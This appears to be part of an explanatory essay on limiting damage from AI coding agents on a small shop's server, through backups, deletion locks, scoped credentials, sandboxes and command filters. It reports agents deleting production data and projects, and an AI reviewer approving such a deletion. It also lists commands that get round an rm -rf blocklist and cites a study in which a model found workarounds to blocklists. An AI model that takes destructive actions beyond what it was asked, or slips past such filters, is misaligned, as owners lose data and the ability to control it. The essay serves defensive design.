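Delayed deletion is a milder protection. The provider accepts the request but keeps the data for a while in case the owner objects. AWS does this when a customer closes an account, keeping the backups for 90 days and then deleting them, even from a locked vault. A one-day delay would probably have saved PocketOS's database, because a company notices quickly when its production database disappears. It would help less with a folder that nobody opens until the end of the month, and not at all if the agent's credentials also let it skip the delay.

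### Credentials for one job

Wang and colleagues point out that valid format, permission and reversibility are independent guarantees. The PocketOS agent's request was well formed, and its token permitted the deletion, but neither check made the deletion reversible. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have stopped the request.

A limited credential gives an agent access only to what one job requires and expires when the job ends. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version of Codex makes the owner's secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts work. The shop's agent can likewise do the Debian upgrade without the hosting account password or the key to the backup machine.

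The payment account key is harder to keep from the agent. The checkout needs the key to take payments, so it is already on the server. An agent with root access can read it there, even if the owner leaves it out of the agent's instructions. The owner can swap it for a test key during the upgrade, or use a firewall outside the server to block traffic to the payment company.

### What the default Codex sandbox allows

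Codex has one of the stricter defaults. On a developer's computer, its commands can write only to the current project and to temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and they have no network access. If the agent needs more access, Codex asks the user. The operating system enforces these limits, and according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs that a command starts inherit them. A faulty cleanup script therefore can't delete files outside those folders.

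If an agent in this sandbox ran `rm -rf "$HOME"`, most of the home directory would survive. The project's working files probably wouldn't, because projects are usually inside the home directory and the agent can write to them. But Codex makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, so every committed version would remain. The drawback is that the agent presumably has to ask before committing its own work.

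Codex also adjusts its advice to how easily someone could undo a mistake. When it starts in a folder under version control, it recommends letting the agent write there; otherwise, it recommends read-only access.

Other coding agents leave more to the user. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that even when the sandbox is on, commands can read most of the machine, including the files where SSH and AWS keep login details. Claude's file-editing tools and any local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. Unless the user changes the settings, a sandbox like this can stop a command from overwriting a password file but not from reading it. Its network limits then have to stop the agent from using the password elsewhere.

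The sandbox in the Copilot app is also off by default, according to GitHub (2026). Once a user turns it on, a command fails with an error if the operating system can't enforce the requested limits. That is the right way for a sandbox to fail, because otherwise the user might unknowingly keep working without protection.

### Why people switch protections off

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it. A person who spent 30 seconds approving each of the 720 would need six hours. Many of the blocked actions were mundane, such as network calls and simple Python scripts. According to the paper, the resulting frustration leads users to switch to full access, which removes the sandbox. Most of the GPT-5.6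 deletions that OpenAI investigated happened in this mode.

Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a sandbox for Windows, users there had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or allow everything. The cloud version of Codex at first had no internet access. OpenAI relaxed this because users wanted to decide for themselves whether to allow it, partly so that agents could install software the users had forgotten to include.

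People who keep the approval prompts may stop reading them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence from a survey of 203 developers, though the sample wasn't representative of all developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than the others, so awareness of the danger evidently isn't enough.

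Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A small shop with no technical staff may find it easier to switch the sandbox off than to work out which folder a failed command needed.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends keeping a few protections that the user can't easily switch off. Hermes blocks twelve patterns of dangerous command even after the user turns off all approval prompts. When it loads, it also locks the setting for skipping those prompts, so malicious text the agent reads later can't change it.

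### Filters that match the wording of a command

A floor made of command patterns catches only the commands its author thought of. If a filter blocks `rm -rf` on the shop's server, an agent can still empty the folder of photographs with any of these:

- `rm --recursive --force /srv/shop/photos`
- `find /srv/shop/photos -delete`
- `rsync -a --delete /tmp/empty/ /srv/shop/photos/`
- a Python script with a single line that removes the folder

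The agent may get past the filter without trying to, because it prefers `find` or chooses it after the first command fails. A test called ShellSieve, described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), had a language model look for ways around 1,709 lists of blocked commands from GitHub, then ran its workarounds in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of workaround. No such list is ever complete, including the one OpenAI extended in July. A sandbox or a read-only disk avoids the problem because it blocks the write whatever the command looks like.

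### Administration needs the rights that a sandbox removes

The upgrade to Debian 13 downloads packages, replaces programs in `/usr`, edits settings in `/etc` and installs a kernel in `/boot`. The default Codex sandbox blocks all of these steps. The owner could approve each exception, but by the end the agent would have permission to change almost everything that matters on the server.

Giving an agent root rights only for the package manager restricts it much less than it seems to. Packages can include installation scripts that run as root, so an agent that can install any package can do anything to the machine. Even with a fixed list of trusted packages, an upgrade can still remove MariaDB or break the network settings.

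The boundary has to go around the whole server. OpenAI similarly advises users whose containers can't run the Codex sandbox to rely on the container for isolation and give Codex full access inside it. On a rented virtual machine, the agent can have root access but no access to the hosting account, the external firewall or the backup machine. This limits the damage to one server and preserves the means of repairing it, but the agent can still ruin that server, which could take its services offline until someone finishes the restore.

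### When the recovery layer fails, costs too much or keeps too much

The 1% failure rate in the calculation is optimistic for an untested backup. Good figures for recovery tools in real use don't seem to exist, but *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using such features in 38 agent harnesses and runtimes. The work was fully recovered in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in ten. Rollback led to a full recovery in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27.

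In one report, a user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command after a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work as well. In another, Kilo Code reverted the main agent's edits but not its subagents' edits. Logs did best, with no outright failures among 25 reports, because people could use them to find the fault and repair it themselves.

These are not failure rates, because most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, where few people post to say that a rollback worked. AI models also did the initial classification, though Hapuarachchi checked every label. But the cases show how easily an untested layer can do less than its users believed, and few of the projects have published their own measurements.

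Storage is a smaller problem for a small shop. Suppose the server holds 200 GB, of which 4 GB changes each day, and the owner keeps 35 daily backups. If each backup after the first stores only the changes, they take up 336 GB in total and cost about $17 a month, assuming a price of five cents per gigabyte. Storing 35 complete copies would cost $350 a month. Storage costs would matter more to a company with a thousand times as much data.

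A deletion lock makes mistakes in the backup settings permanent too. In *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, an AWS customer describes accidentally putting a backup with no expiry date into a locked vault intended for six-day retention. The reply was that nobody, including AWS, could remove it. Going by AWS's documentation, closing the entire account would delete the backup, but only after at least 90 days. The compliance lock itself also becomes irreversible once its grace period ends, so a person should set it rather than the agent.

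Locks and delays can also conflict with privacy law. In the European Union, customers can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. If a customer of the shop asks on 3 March and the owner locks each nightly backup for 35 days, the customer's data stays in that morning's backup until 7 April. Some regulators tolerate a delay for backups that nobody uses in the meantime. But if the agent ruins the database on 20 March, restoring the 3 March backup puts the customer back on the mailing list. The owner therefore needs a separately stored list of erasures to apply after every restore. A shorter lock reduces the conflict but leaves the owner less time to notice a mistake.

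### What enforcement leaves to judgement

People who favour training argue that a sandbox cannot distinguish a deletion the owner wants from one the owner doesn't. The shop's owner asked for disk space, and the old logs and the photographs are both folders on the same disk that the same command can delete. OpenAI notes that an instruction as ordinary as "clean the folder" can lead to a destructive command. Blocking all deletions would make the job impossible, and allowing them means relying on the agent to pick the right folder. OpenAI's own engineers don't consider the Codex sandbox sufficient by itself. In *Codex サンドボックスの内部*, Bolin (2026) calls training and alignment the foundation and protections in the harness an addition.

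Some harnesses have a second model review risky commands, but the reviewer may have no more information about the owner's wishes than the agent does. Vaughan describes a case from April 2026 in which Codex was rewriting a project from Python to Go. The agent decided the rewrite was complete enough to clean up and asked to delete the project, and the reviewer approved. To judge that request properly, the reviewer would have had to check whether the new program did everything the old one had.

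The argument is strong against sandboxes and filters, which need rules set in advance about what to allow, but weaker against backups. A backup of the whole server keeps both the logs and the photographs, so nobody has to predict which the owner will miss. The owner pays to store some unneeded files, but can wait until a mistake becomes obvious before deciding which ones matter.

The owner can restore deleted files only while the backups last. If the agent deletes the pictures of Christmas products in January, the owner may not look for them until November, long after a 35-day lock has expired. A model that recognised seasonal stock, or asked before deleting pictures that nobody had opened for a month, would prevent this loss. Backups also can't recall an email that the agent has sent to every customer.

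Someone also has to choose what to back up. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends sorting actions before deployment by whether people can reverse them, compensate for them, pause them or not repair them at all, and requiring more evidence and independent review before the least repairable ones. The owner can do this for a shop they built. An agent sent to an unfamiliar server may find three databases, two of them abandoned, and an upload folder that isn't backed up. A rule written for another machine won't cover that folder, but a good administrator would look for it before changing anything.

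Both arguments apply to the photographs on the shop's server. According to the journal, the agent moved them at 10:02 from `/srv/shop/photos` to `/data/photos`. If the backup machine collects only `/srv/shop`, that night's backup contains no photographs. Older backups still contain them, and the locks protect those backups, but the last one expires 35 days later. After that, the only copy is on the second disk. If that disk fails, the photographs are lost, even though every protection worked as the owner configured it.

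The agent couldn't have corrected the backup settings, because the owner had deliberately denied it access to the backup machine. It could only have told the owner that the folder had moved, which depends on the model checking where the backups come from. The owner could instead have set the backup machine to back up every disk, or to raise an alarm when a backup suddenly shrinks. Either would have worked without the model's help, if the owner had thought of it before the agent moved the folder.
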